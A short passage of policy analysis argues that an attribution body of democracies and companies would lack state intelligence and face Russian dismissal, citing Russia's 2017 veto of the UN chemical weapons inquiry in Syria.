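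Such a body would still lack the secret intelligence that usually connects operators to a government, unless states chose to share it. Including the rivals would probably make it useless. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a United Nations inquiry into chemical weapons in Syria after investigators blamed the Syrian government, Russia's ally, for a sarin attack. A group of democracies and companies could work without Russia's consent, but Russia would dismiss its findings. The group would therefore be more useful for coordinating sanctions and informing voters than for settling disputes under an agreement between Russia and the United States.
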